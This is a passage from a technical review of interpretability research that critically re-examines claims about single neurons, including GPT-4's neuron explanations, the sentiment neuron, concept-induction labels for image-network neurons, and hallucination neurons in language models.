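Despite these results, the neurons may still have a causal role. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. But 20% of a layer is 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the output as it should. In the middle and later layers, even swapping a whole layer had too little effect, so they had to swap several consecutive layers at once.

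OpenAI had warned that its explanations cover only how a neuron responds to text, not its effects later in the network. The causal results are therefore consistent with what it published, but they contradict a natural reading of the labels, because many people who look up a "location neuron" want to know which part of the network handles locations.

### Scoring without reading the description

Chen tested how well a rule that ignores the descriptions could score on the same data. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. The rule predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every token in the others. It averaged a score of 0.227 on the 400 neurons and scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of them.

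The rule works because half of the excerpts were chosen for their high activations. If a neuron fires equally strongly on six tokens in each of the top five excerpts and on nothing else, the rule is wrong about 290 of the 320 tokens it marks. It is still right about every token in the other five excerpts, so it scores √(30/610), or 0.22.

| Basis of the prediction | Average score on the 400 neurons |
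|---|---|
| The true average activation of each excerpt | 0.288 |
| The order of the excerpts | 0.227 |
| The description, read by Jev | 0.197 |
| The description, read by GPT-4 | 0.160 |
| Another neuron's description, read by Jev | 0.017 |

The first row gives the highest score a prediction can reach if it gives every token in an excerpt the same value. It shows how high a simulator could score just by telling active excerpts from inactive ones. Making this prediction requires knowing the real activations, so it isn't a usable method.

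GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so this doesn't mean that it cheated. Chen also chose the rule after looking at the data, which makes the rule look somewhat better than one fixed in advance would. In the last row, Jev's score almost vanished when Chen shuffled the descriptions, which shows that Jev relied heavily on them. Chen reports no such control for GPT-4.

A formula in the paper splits a score into the part that comes from distinguishing tokens within an excerpt and the part that comes from distinguishing excerpts:

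r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. For GPT-4, the averages are r_w = 0.143, r_b = 0.270, η = 0.288 and η̂ = 0.296. Putting these into the formula gives about 0.13 for the first part and 0.02 for the second. This is approximate because the formula applies to each neuron separately, but it suggests that most of GPT-4's score came from predicting individual tokens. Jev's lead of 0.037 over GPT-4 is more doubtful, because about 0.027 of it came from distinguishing excerpts and Jev may have seen OpenAI's published data during its training.

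Chen found a much stronger shortcut in fuzzing, a newer test often used on sparse autoencoder features. A model reads a description and a text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the stored tests for 500 features of the smallest GPT-2, 91% of the positive examples had the feature's highest activation on the middle token. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, and this rule would score 0.880 if the marks on the negative examples were placed randomly.

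Chen used 49 features to test whether such shortcuts have led to wrong conclusions. Jev ranked the features similarly on the stored snippets and on text without the position cue (a rank correlation of 0.73), although the scores were lower without the cue. With so few features and only one scorer, the test could have missed a partial reordering.

### Which published figures hold up

Chen's re-run matched the published score for all 400 neurons, but it reused GPT-4's stored predictions, so it confirmed only the last step, the score calculation. The activations contain small errors because, as OpenAI reported in August 2023, it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of their activation function. In the smallest GPT-2, the typical error was 0.009, and one activation in 1,000 was off by more than 0.17. Errors of this size shouldn't change many correlations by much, but they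 could push weak activations across zero, which matters when every activation above zero counts as firing.

The average score of about 0.16, with GPT-4 as the simulator and top-and-random excerpts, also holds. The result is weak, because predictions based only on the order of the excerpts score higher.

This objection is weaker against the count of at least 1,000 neurons scoring above 0.8. Chen's rule could score 0.8 on a neuron that fires equally strongly wherever it fires only if the neuron fired on about 250 of the 320 tokens in its top excerpts. Few neurons with a specific description are likely to do that, so most scores this high must come from predicting the right tokens. The count is therefore credible as a claim about top-activating behaviour, though a new set of excerpts would probably replace some of the neurons on the list. The re-test of 300 neurons counts against calling them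 "well explained" if that means a neuron fires on what its description covers and on little else, and GPT-4's score can't identify the neurons that do meet this standard.

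## The sentiment neuron and its control comparisons

Four years before Huang and colleagues trained classifiers on random neurons from GPT-2 XL, two researchers used random units in a similar way to question the sentiment neuron, one of the best-known findings about a single unit.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. The network read text one character at a time and, after each character, updated its state, a list of 4,096 numbers called units. It trained for a month on 82 million reviews, without sentiment labels.

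OpenAI's researchers ran labelled reviews through the trained network, recorded its state after the last character, and trained a linear classifier on those states to separate positive reviews from negative ones. They used an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and this led the researchers to one that predicted sentiment very well.

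On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, a single threshold on this unit was 92.30% accurate, while a classifier using all 4,096 units was 92.88% accurate. Because of this small gap, Radford and colleagues suggest that this one unit represents "almost all information the model retains" about sentiment.

They also tested whether the unit has a causal role by fixing its value at 1 or −1 while the network generated text. They published five random samples for each setting. At 1, the samples praise a pair of trousers, a hammock and other products. At −1, all five contain complaints, though three also contain praise.

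The positive samples are weak evidence, because the training data contain over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Counting only those two kinds, a network with no unit fixed would write five positive reviews in a row at least 40% of the time (5/6 to the fifth power). The negative samples are stronger evidence, but the paper gives no counts from a larger sample and no samples with a different unit fixed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability studies too often leave out a null hypothesis. Here, the null hypothesis could be that fixing a random unit changes the sentiment just as often.

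### Reproducing the finding

Radford and colleagues released the network's weights, so other people can study the same unit. Chada (2017), in the blog post *Sentiment Neuron*, found it at number 2388 and tried it on restaurant and other business reviews from Yelp. Calling a review positive whenever the unit's value was above zero gave an accuracy of about 93.67%, against 94.86% for a classifier trained on the whole state. (Anyone who repeats this should check how their software counts. Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data* uses number 2389, because it counts from one.)

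The finding also holds in retrained networks. A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* describes a second network, trained with almost the same settings, whose best unit reached 92.42% on IMDB. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained their own version and again found one strongly predictive unit. Its sign was reversed, as they report it also was in NVIDIA's reproduction, but this doesn't affect a classifier, which can reverse the weight. These results are good evidence that networks of this design tend to develop a sentiment neuron when trained on these reviews.

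### Removing the neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest then re-tested the original unit, using the released weights and four datasets. SST and MR aren't independent, because both contain short film reviews from the same source, relabelled for SST. CR contains customer reviews from Amazon. For each dataset, they trained one classifier on all the units, one on all except the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron only.

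| Accuracy (%) | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, and Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the neuron hinders the classifier there. However, SST's standard test set has 1,821 sentences, so a difference of 0.11 points would be two sentences.

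They also removed each of the other units in turn. The most helpful removal raised accuracy on SST to 92.15%, but the removed unit was barely better than chance when used alone. This was the best of 4,096 attempts, so luck probably explains most of the gain. Removing several such units together brought no substantial improvement, which also suggests luck.

### Informative, sufficient and necessary

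These results bear on three different claims about the sentiment neuron. The neuron is informative if its activation predicts sentiment better than chance. It is sufficient if a classifier using only this neuron does about as well as one using the whole state. It is necessary if a classifier without it does clearly worse.

The re-test confirms that the neuron is informative, since it alone gave an accuracy of between 84% and 92% on every dataset. Whether it is sufficient depends on the text. Using only the neuron lowered accuracy by 0.82 points on IMDB, close to the original 0.58, and by about three points on the three datasets of short reviews. On SST, that drop means 39% more errors. Radford and colleagues reported the accuracy of the neuron alone only for IMDB, which was the most favourable of the four datasets in the re-test.

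The re-test contradicts the claim that a classifier needs the neuron. Radford and colleagues never explicitly made this claim, but their phrase "almost all information" is easy to misread as meaning that the other 4,095 units carry very little information about sentiment. It is roughly right for IMDB that the neuron carries nearly everything the state contains about sentiment, but the other units carry much of the same information. They can therefore also predict sentiment well and replace the neuron almost completely.

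Donnelly and Roegiest also overstate their case in concluding that the neuron doesn't contain "all or most" of the knowledge needed. If guessing gives 50%, the neuron alone achieves 92% of the whole state's improvement over guessing on SST and 98% on IMDB.

With all units, the re-test reproduced the 2017 accuracies to within 0.7 points on all four datasets. It also measured accuracy without the neuron, which the 2017 paper did not report, and that result weakened the original conclusion. Someone who repeated only the published analysis would have confirmed every number and might still have believed that sentiment was localized in one unit.

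### One neuron against a hundred

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units each, apparently on SST. The accuracies formed roughly a bell curve, with the sentiment neuron's accuracy in the lower tail, so most random sets did better than the neuron. The paper does not report the average or the spread.

Testing random sets of 100 units is a fair way to check whether sentiment is localized in the sentiment neuron. Each set has only a 2.4% probability of including that neuron, so if no other unit carried information about sentiment, nearly all the sets would have scored close to chance.

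Comparing the sentiment neuron with sets of other units is not a fair test of whether the neuron is special, because a classifier can combine many weak signals. If each of 100 units predicted sentiment correctly 57% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 92% of the time, more than the sentiment neuron's 88.52% on SST. Real units share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the sets would still have an advantage.

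A matched control uses the same number of units on both sides, as well as the same classifier and training data. There are several ways to do this:

- Compare the sentiment neuron with every other unit on its own. This shows how unusual it is.
- Compare 100 random units with the sentiment neuron plus 99 random units. This shows what it adds to a group.
- Compare the 100 units with the largest weights with 100 random ones. This shows whether the ranking finds better units than chance does.

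Donnelly and Roegiest made the first of these comparisons on SST and IMDB. They report that some units rival the sentiment neuron, while many predict sentiment poorly. So the sentiment neuron is much better than a typical unit but may not be unique. The most useful figure would be the accuracy of the next-best unit, measured on reviews that were not used to select it.

The classifier has to stay the same because it can affect the result as much as the choice of neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared equal numbers of top-ranked, random and bottom-ranked neurons in a multilingual version of BERT. They covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, and used two kinds of classifier. In about half of the combinations, one classifier did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than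 the other did with its own top-ranked ones. (The section on hallucination neurons covers random controls from the same layers of modern language models.)

As with parts of speech in BERT, some of the random units' accuracy may come from the classifier itself. Training the same classifier on 100 units of an untrained network would help show how much.

### Words added at the end

The classifiers use the state after the last character, so the end of a text might influence them too much. To test this, Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review. They repeated the test with classifiers trained on the average state over the whole text.

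| Accuracy (%) | SST | MR | CR | IMDB, one word | IMDB, ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state, nothing added | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 | 92.28 |
| Final state, "Wonderful" | 52.17 | 57.22 | 77.06 | 91.16 | 50.30 |
| Final state, "Terrible" | 72.16 | 59.52 | 48.01 | 90.69 | 53.17 |
| Average state, nothing added | 88.03 | 82.97 | 89.52 | 92.82 | 92.82 |
| Average state, "Wonderful" | 89.13 | 82.88 | 90.05 | 92.87 | 89.73 |
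| Average state, "Terrible" | 89.02 | 83.63 | 90.98 | 92.91 | 92.68 |

One word was enough to ruin the final-state classifier on SST and MR. It took ten words on IMDB, where reviews are about ten times as long. The average state was much more robust but less accurate on unaltered short reviews.

These classifiers used all 4,096 units, so the results don't show how much of the problem comes from the sentiment neuron. It probably contributes, because OpenAI reports that words like "best" and "horrendous" change its value sharply. Radford and colleagues described the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment. If that description is right, the neuron should change sharply after "Terrible", and only the broader label, "the sentiment of the review", is wrong. Repeating the test with the neuron alone would show how much narrower the label needs to be.

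### What a removal test can miss

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs but not from the network, so it could still influence the other units at every character as the network read each review. Some of those units may predict sentiment only because they receive that information from the sentiment neuron. Testing this would require holding the neuron at zero or at its average value while the network reads, then training a new classifier on the other units. One could also check whether the network becomes worse at predicting the next character. Until someone runs these tests, we know only that a classifier doesn't need the neuron, not whether the network does.

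Setting units to zero can also understate their role. For grammatical gender in Spanish, Antverg and Belinkov zeroed 50 neurons in an early layer of their model, and only 1% of its predictions were wrong. When they shifted the same neurons towards their average values for the other gender, 49% were wrong, and in 37% of all cases the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. Fixing the sentiment neuron at −1 is closer to shifting it than to zeroing it, so the generated complaints would still be evidence of a causal role even if zeroing the neuron had no effect.

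Average accuracy can also hide lower accuracy on particular classes, as *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) showed for image networks. Similarly, the sentiment neuron could matter for a small group of reviews, such as those that change tone halfway through, without much effect on overall accuracy for the four datasets.

A unit that a trained network can do without may have been important earlier in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) studied channels in ResNet-50 that respond mainly to one class. Removing these channels from the early and middle layers of the trained network did less damage than removing random ones. But discouraging such selectivity from the start of training made the final network significantly worse, while discouraging it from the fifth pass through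 the data onwards made little difference. A test on the trained review network therefore can't rule out that the sentiment neuron was important earlier in training.

Other networks may not have a single sentiment neuron to remove. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) reports that one direction in the internal state of several newer language models captures most of the sentiment in a text, and that intervening on this direction affects the models' behaviour on tasks including SST. If that direction combines many neurons, removing any one of them would probably change little, even if sentiment is important to the model.

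## Concept-induction labels, their confirmation threshold and retrained networks

When other researchers retrained the network behind the sentiment neuron, they searched all its units for one that predicted sentiment, so the unit didn't need to have the same number as in the original network. Researchers at Kansas State University have also repeated a finding about neurons on retrained networks. They mainly counted how many labels passed a fixed threshold, and it is less clear what a similar count on a retrained network confirms.

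Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, trained the image classifier ResNet50V2 to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and skyscrapers, in photographs from ADE20K. They then labelled the 64 neurons of a late layer as follows:

1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and find the neuron's highest activation.
2. Put the photographs that reach at least 80% of this maximum in a positive set, and those that reach at most 20% in a negative set.
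3. Search for a description that fits the positive photographs and not the negative ones. This step is called concept induction. The candidates come from an ontology, a hierarchy of about two million categories taken from Wikipedia, and ADE20K's lists of objects link each photograph to it.
4. Download images from Google with the label as the search term, and run 80% of them through the network. The label is "confirmed" if at least 80% of these images activate the neuron.
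5. Use the remaining images for a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether the neuron's activations on these target images tend to be higher than on images for the other labels.

Neuron 1, for example, got the label "cross walk". Of 186 crosswalk images from the web, 165 (88.7%) activated it, so the label was confirmed. In the held-out test, 43 of 47 crosswalk images (91%) activated it, compared with 29% of the images for other labels, a highly significant difference. Twenty neurons had a confirmed label, and 19 of these also passed the significance test.

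The web images are essential because coverage, the score from the third step, is weak evidence for a label. Coverage is the share of photographs that the description sorts correctly into the two sets. Suppose ten photographs strongly activate a neuron and 990 barely do. A description that fits none of the thousand photographs has a coverage of 0.99. In the study, every label's coverage was above 0.96. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 web images for it activated the neuron.

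### What counts as activating a neuron

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, counts an image as activating a neuron if it produces at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation. For neuron 1, whose maximum is 10.90, the threshold would be 8.72. The paper reports that 43 of the 47 held-out crosswalk images met this threshold, but that their median activation was 4.13. These figures can't both be correct, because if 43 of the 47 images had activations of at least 8.72, the median would also be at least 8.72.

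The published numbers fit a threshold of zero instead. If a neuron activates above zero on fewer than half of the images, its median activation is zero. This pattern holds for the non-target images (those for other labels) in all 20 rows of the results. For example, neuron 30 activates on 49.93% of them and has a median of 0.00, while neuron 8 activates on 54.40% and has a median of 0.32. A follow-up paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), confirms the threshold by listing the same percentages under the heading "> 0".

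A confirmed label therefore means that the neuron's recall on web images is at least 0.8 at the most lenient threshold possible. Someone who repeated the study with the threshold described in 2023 would almost certainly fail to confirm even "cross walk", since fewer than half of the held-out images can have reached 8.72. They might then conclude that the finding was wrong, although the error was only in how it was described.

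The rule also doesn't take into account how often the neuron fires on other images. Neuron 43's label is "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway. It fired on 96% of the images for this label and 85% of those for other labels. A neuron like this could be confirmed with many labels that have nothing to do with motorways. One could measure how easy the threshold is to meet by giving each neuron another neuron's label and counting how many still pass, but the paper doesn't report this control.

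### The same scenes, a retrained network

In 2025, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler retrained ResNet50V2 on the original ten kinds of scene and on four other sets (*Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*). They automated the procedure and used 80 web images per label for the threshold and 20 for the significance test.

| Scenes | Photographs | Neurons above the 80% threshold | Also significant |
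|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, original study | 6,187 | 20 | 19 |
| The same ten, retrained | 6,187 | 19 | 15 |
| Ten others | 983 | 23 | 17 |
| A further ten | 676 | not printed | 15 |
| All thirty | 7,846 | 19 | 19 |
| Fifty | 8,741 | 8 | 7 |

Akkamahadevi and colleagues describe the results as comparable to the original, which is fair for most of the counts. If each of 64 neurons independently had about a one-in-four chance of passing, the difference in the number passing between two training runs would have a standard deviation of about 5, so the gap between 15 and 19 could easily be due to chance. The drop from 19 to 7 with fifty kinds of scene is probably real. They suggest that the added scenes had too few photographs and that more neurons responded to several kinds of scene. But they trained only one network per set, so nobody knows how much the count varies between runs on the same photographs.

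The counts can also make the labels look more varied than they are. In the second set of ten scenes, ten of the 17 significant labels are "mountain". Nine of the scenes are indoors, such as attics and offices, and the tenth is snowy mountains. The other labels are mostly for indoor objects, so a neuron that responds to anything outdoors could pass the test as a mountain neuron. One of the ten neurons labelled "mountain" fired on every held-out mountain image and on 91% of the other images.

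For the original ten scenes, only three labels passed the threshold with exactly the same wording both in the first network and after retraining: "skyscraper", "night table" and "mountain and bushes". Each belonged to a neuron with a different number after retraining. This is some evidence that networks of this design, trained on these scenes, tend to develop a neuron that favours skyscrapers, but it doesn't confirm the label of any neuron in the first network.

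### What a neuron's number means

Akkamahadevi and colleagues report that neuron 22's label changed from "skyscraper" to "bus and autobus". They attribute this to randomness in training and to concept induction's sensitivity to small differences in activation patterns. The second explanation implies that the same neuron behaved slightly differently the second time, but neuron 22 in one network is not the same neuron as neuron 22 in the other.

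The next layer receives a weighted sum of the layer's activations, Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where vᵢ is its weight for neuron i. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping neurons 22 and 9 along with all their weights leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 64 neurons can be ordered in 64! ways, or about 10⁸⁹, and all of these networks classify every photograph identically. If the network is retrained from new random weights, there is therefore no reason to expect a skyscraper neuron in position 22 again.

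The published labels agree with this. The original network had 20 neurons above the threshold and the retrained one had 19. If the positions were unrelated, about six numbers (20 × 19 / 64) should appear in both lists. Five do, and their labels have nothing in common:

| Neuron number | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | shower stall, cistern | chain, chandelier |
| 16 | mountain, bushes | button panel, oven |
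| 18 | slope | bench, night table |
| 22 | skyscraper | bus, autobus |
| 30 | teapot, saucepan | pillow, desk lamp |

The new label for neuron number 22 is therefore not evidence against the old one. This case differs from the label changes between ADE20K and Pascal, where the weights stayed fixed and both labels described the same neuron.

### Matching neurons by their activations

Comparing the two networks' activations on the same photographs can show whether the retrained network has a counterpart to the old neuron 22. Suppose the old neuron 22 has activations of 4, 5, 0 and 1 on four photographs, the first two of skyscrapers, the third of a kitchen and the fourth of a bus. On the same photographs, the new neuron 22 has activations of 0, 1, 0 and 4, and the new neuron 9 has 3, 5, 0 and 0. The new neuron 9 is the better match because its correlation with the old neuron is 0.97, compared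 with −0.26 for the new neuron 22.

For the two Kansas State networks, this would take 64 × 64, or 4,096, correlations over existing photographs. The candidate match for each old neuron is the new neuron with the highest correlation. The highest of 64 correlations will usually be positive even if the old neuron has no true counterpart. Many neurons in the two networks also probably rise and fall together because both networks learned to separate the same ten scenes. Researchers therefore need to compare the highest correlation with a baseline, such as the randomly mixed neurons that Gurnee and colleagues used for GPT-2.

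The two studies of universal neurons in GPT-2 found a close counterpart for only about 1% to 6% of neurons. In a layer of 64 neurons, that would be between one and four, though these shares may not apply to an image network with ten outputs, which is very different from a language model. Still, the studies show that a method can find similar numbers of labelled neurons in two networks even if hardly any neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other.

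A match would allow a much better test of concept induction. If the old neuron 22 and the new neuron 9 had almost the same activations, the method should give them the same or similar labels, and different labels would count against the method. If an old neuron has no single counterpart, one could check whether a weighted sum of several new neurons' activations predicts its activations. If so, the second network carries the same information but spreads it over more neurons.

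### Thirty-two labels on SUN2012

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied the method to SUN2012, another collection of scene photographs. They also switched to the InceptionV3 network, which classified these scenes better than ResNet50V2. Of its 64 neurons, 32 had a confirmed label, and 29 of these passed the significance test.

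They compare the 32 neurons from SUN2012, counted before the significance test, with the 19 from ADE20K, counted after it. The matching comparisons are 32 with 20 before the test and 29 with 19 after it. The method still labelled more neurons on SUN2012, but the reason is unclear because both the photographs and the network changed.

The table below shows six of the 32 neurons. The first percentage is from the about 80 web images used to decide whether the label was confirmed, and the next two are from the held-out images.

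| Neuron | Label | Target images | Target, held out | Non-target, held out | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | crosswalk | 81% | 95% | 23% | < 0.00001 |
| 16 | skyscraper, river water | 80% | 70% | 43% | 0.0005 |
| 21 | bedroom, duvet | 85% | 65% | 46% | 0.003 |
| 23 | fence | 99% | 100% | 79% | 0.0006 |
| 41 | pole, handrail | 85% | 90% | 69% | 0.027 |
| 28 | cars | 98% | 95% | 73% | 0.27 |

Five of the confirmed neurons (7, 16, 21, 33 and 40) would have failed the 80% threshold on the held-out images. All five had passed narrowly the first time, with between 80% and 85%. Each label has only about 20 held-out target images, and a neuron that fires on 80% of such images in the long run will fall below 80% in a sample of 20 about 37% of the time. So these five results don't refute the labels. Across all 32 neurons, the average share of target images that a neuron fired on fell only slightly,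 from 91% to 89%.

A fixed threshold makes similar neurons look different. Neuron 33 fired on exactly 80% of its images in the first step, so firing on one fewer would have left it unconfirmed. Publishing every neuron's percentage with a margin of error, and counting the neurons clearly above the threshold, would be more informative.

The high rates on non-target images are a bigger problem. In the held-out test, 19 of the 32 neurons fired on more than half of the images for other labels. If neuron 23 fires, the odds that the image shows a fence rise by a factor of only 1.27 (100% divided by 79%). The factor is about 4 for neuron 47 and crosswalks.

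### Why a significant difference is weaker than selectivity

A p-value of 0.0006 makes neuron 23 sound like a fence detector, but the Mann-Whitney test asks a much easier question. It checks whether the AUROC for target against non-target images differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. Ignoring ties, the test statistic is

z = (AUROC − 0.5) / √((m + n + 1) / 12mn),

where m is the number of target images and n the number of non-target images. The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

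With 20 target images and about 620 others, an AUROC of 0.63 is enough to pass the test. With ten times as many of each, 0.54 would be enough, although a neuron with that AUROC is nearly useless for recognising anything. The p-value therefore depends on the number of images as well as the neuron. In the original study, neuron 18 passed the test for "slope" with a z that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60.

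Neuron 18 also passed with two other labels. Dalal and colleagues had also labeled the same neurons with GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect, which proposed "outdoor scenery" and "dining" for this one. For each of the three labels, the neuron activated on more than 90% of the web images in the first step and showed a significant difference in the second. Neuron 38 passed both as a bathroom neuron and as a living-room neuron.

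These results are compatible. Each method compared its target images with the images for its own other labels, and a neuron can respond a little more than average to slopes, dining and outdoor scenery. The results would conflict only if each label were meant to name the only thing that activates the neuron. A reader who sees only one of the three labels could easily interpret it that way.

A neuron can also pass the test when its firing is almost useless for predicting whether an image shows the labelled concept. In the original study's held-out images, neuron 43 fired on 39 of 40 images of central reservations and on about 575 of the 673 other images. Its precision was therefore 6.4%, compared with 5.6% for picking images at random. The difference in activation was still highly significant because the neuron usually fired more strongly on central reservations, with a median activation of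 8.08 against 3.60 for the other images.

Some of the non-target images may show the concept, because the researchers sorted images by search term. For example, firing on an image found with "building" counts against a "skyscraper" neuron, even if the image shows a skyscraper. This can't explain most of neuron 22's 56% rate on non-target images, because even if it fired on every image for "building" and for "edifice, skyscraper", it must also have fired on about half of the rest.

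### The researchers' own response

In the error-margin paper, Dalal and colleagues accept that the neurons have low precision and argue that this is to be expected, because a network can spread information over groups of neurons. They propose publishing an error margin with each label, calculated at several thresholds. The margin is the share of non-target images that activate the neuron. For neuron 43, it is 85% at a threshold of zero, 58% at 20% of the neuron's maximum activation, 20% at 40%, and 3% at 60%.

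This is much more informative than the word "confirmed", but a higher threshold also excludes target images, and the main table of margins gives the share of target images only for a threshold of zero. For example, only 1.5% of non-target images activate neuron 1 above 40% of its maximum. But that threshold is 4.36 (40% of 10.90), which is higher than the median of 4.13 for the held-out crosswalk images, so more than half of those images would fall below it.

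Dalal and colleagues also misread their margin. One neuron is labelled "buffet", and its margin is 12.4%, the share of non-buffet images that activate it above 20% of its maximum. They conclude that when the neuron fires this strongly, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That would follow only if the margin were the share of detections that are wrong. Suppose that ten of 1,000 images show a buffet and the neuron fires this strongly on all ten. It would also do so on about 123 of the other 990, so more than 90% of its detections would be wrong.

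To check the margins on other images, they paid people to add missing annotations to 1,050 photographs from ADE20K. They tested 33 concepts at four thresholds, and in 72 of the 132 tests the share of non-target images that activated the neurons was significantly lower on ADE20K than on Google images. For some concepts the share was higher on ADE20K. At the 20% threshold, it rose from 12.4% on Google images to 25.8% for "buffet" and from 6.8% to 16.4% for "cross walk".

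A further test gave a p-value of 0.0000006, but it adds little because it combined only the results that were already significant. The margins are therefore useful estimates for the web images, but they aren't upper limits for every collection.

Their results for groups of neurons are more promising. Neuron 22 fired on 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of others, while neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 all fired on 81% of skyscraper images and only 13% of others. Requiring all four to fire therefore removes most of the false detections, though it misses more skyscrapers. This supports a claim about the group but weakens the case for calling neuron 22 a skyscraper neuron.

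### Testing labels on generated images

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, the 2026 paper with the curly-coat neuron, also tests each label on new images, but first removes neurons that have no clear preference. Ji and colleagues divide the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by the median and keep the neuron only if the ratio is high. A neuron like number 43, which fires fairly strongly on most images, would have a low ratio, whereas the Kansas State method can confirm a label for such a neuron.

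For each remaining neuron, they take the 20 photographs with the highest activations, crop them to the part that activates the neuron, and sort the crops into clusters. Each cluster gets its own candidate labels, so a neuron that responds to two unrelated things can have labels for both. A text-to-image model then generates pictures of each candidate, and the activation rate measures how consistently these pictures activate the neuron.

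In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, concept-induction labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect using the same list of 3,000 common words. The concept-induction method is designed to discard unsuitable neurons and labels that fail the test, and this alone would raise its average. The comparison is fair only if CLIP-Dissect's labels went through the same selection.

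The final layer provides a more independent check, because each neuron there stands for a known class. Ji and colleagues measured how similar the labels were to the class names. With the 3,000 words, their method scored 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect 0.787. With the concepts from Broden, their method scored 0.785 and CLIP-Dissect 0.794. The two methods score almost equally when the right answer is known, so the new method's large advantage in activation rate probably overstates how much more accurate its labels are.

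Generated images don't come from the probing dataset, which is an advantage, but they can make the activation rate misleadingly low or high. In the original Kansas State study, the crosswalk images that failed to activate neuron 1 were mostly computer-generated, so a low rate may be due to the style of the pictures. A high rate may be due to the background, since a model asked for a crosswalk will usually draw a road as well.

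Like the 80% threshold, the activation rate covers only images that fit the label, so it doesn't test whether the neuron also responds to other images. The same text-to-image model could help test this by generating images that almost fit the label. For the curly-coat neuron, these could be dogs with short, smooth coats and woollen rugs with no dog on them. If the smooth-coated dogs activated the neuron as strongly as curly coats do, "dog" would be the better label.

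## Hallucination neurons and three studies that partly disagree

Concept induction labels each neuron separately. In December 2025, researchers instead reported that a small set of neurons, fewer than 0.1% of a language model's feed-forward neurons, is enough to predict when the model will hallucinate, that is, state something false as fact. They called these H-neurons and reported that changing their activations also changes the model's behaviour.

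Two studies tested whether a classifier that uses hallucination neurons still works on questions unlike those it was trained on. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, April 2026) found that it mostly doesn't. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) found that the classifier beat chance in every case tested, but also found signs that the selection method could have picked many other neurons instead.

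### How the method selects neurons

The original method has five steps:

1. Ask the model each question from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, ten times with random sampling. Keep a question only if all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong, without counting refusals as wrong answers. The researchers kept 1,000 questions of each kind.
2. Have GPT-4o mark the tokens in each response that state the answer itself.
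3. Calculate each neuron's contribution at every token. This is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to its layer's output, divided by the length of the whole output. Average it over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.
4. Train a classifier on the contributions of all the neurons. The positive examples are the answer tokens of wrong answers. The negative examples are the answer tokens of right answers and the other tokens of both.
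5. Keep the neurons to which the classifier gives a positive weight.

For example, a neuron with an activation of 0.5 and output weights of length 2 adds a vector of length 1. If the layer's whole output has length 20, the neuron's contribution is 0.05. (Anyone who repeats step 4 should follow the researchers' description, because the formula they print beside it swaps the labels for right and wrong answers.)

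The classifier in step 4 is a sparse logistic regression. It estimates the probability of a hallucination as σ(θ·x), where x lists the contributions, θ the weights, and σ turns any number into a probability. Training minimises

prediction error + λ Σ|θⱼ|.

The second term is an L1 penalty, which OpenAI's researchers also used to find the sentiment neuron. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons selected. The original researchers tried several values of λ and chose the one that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed.

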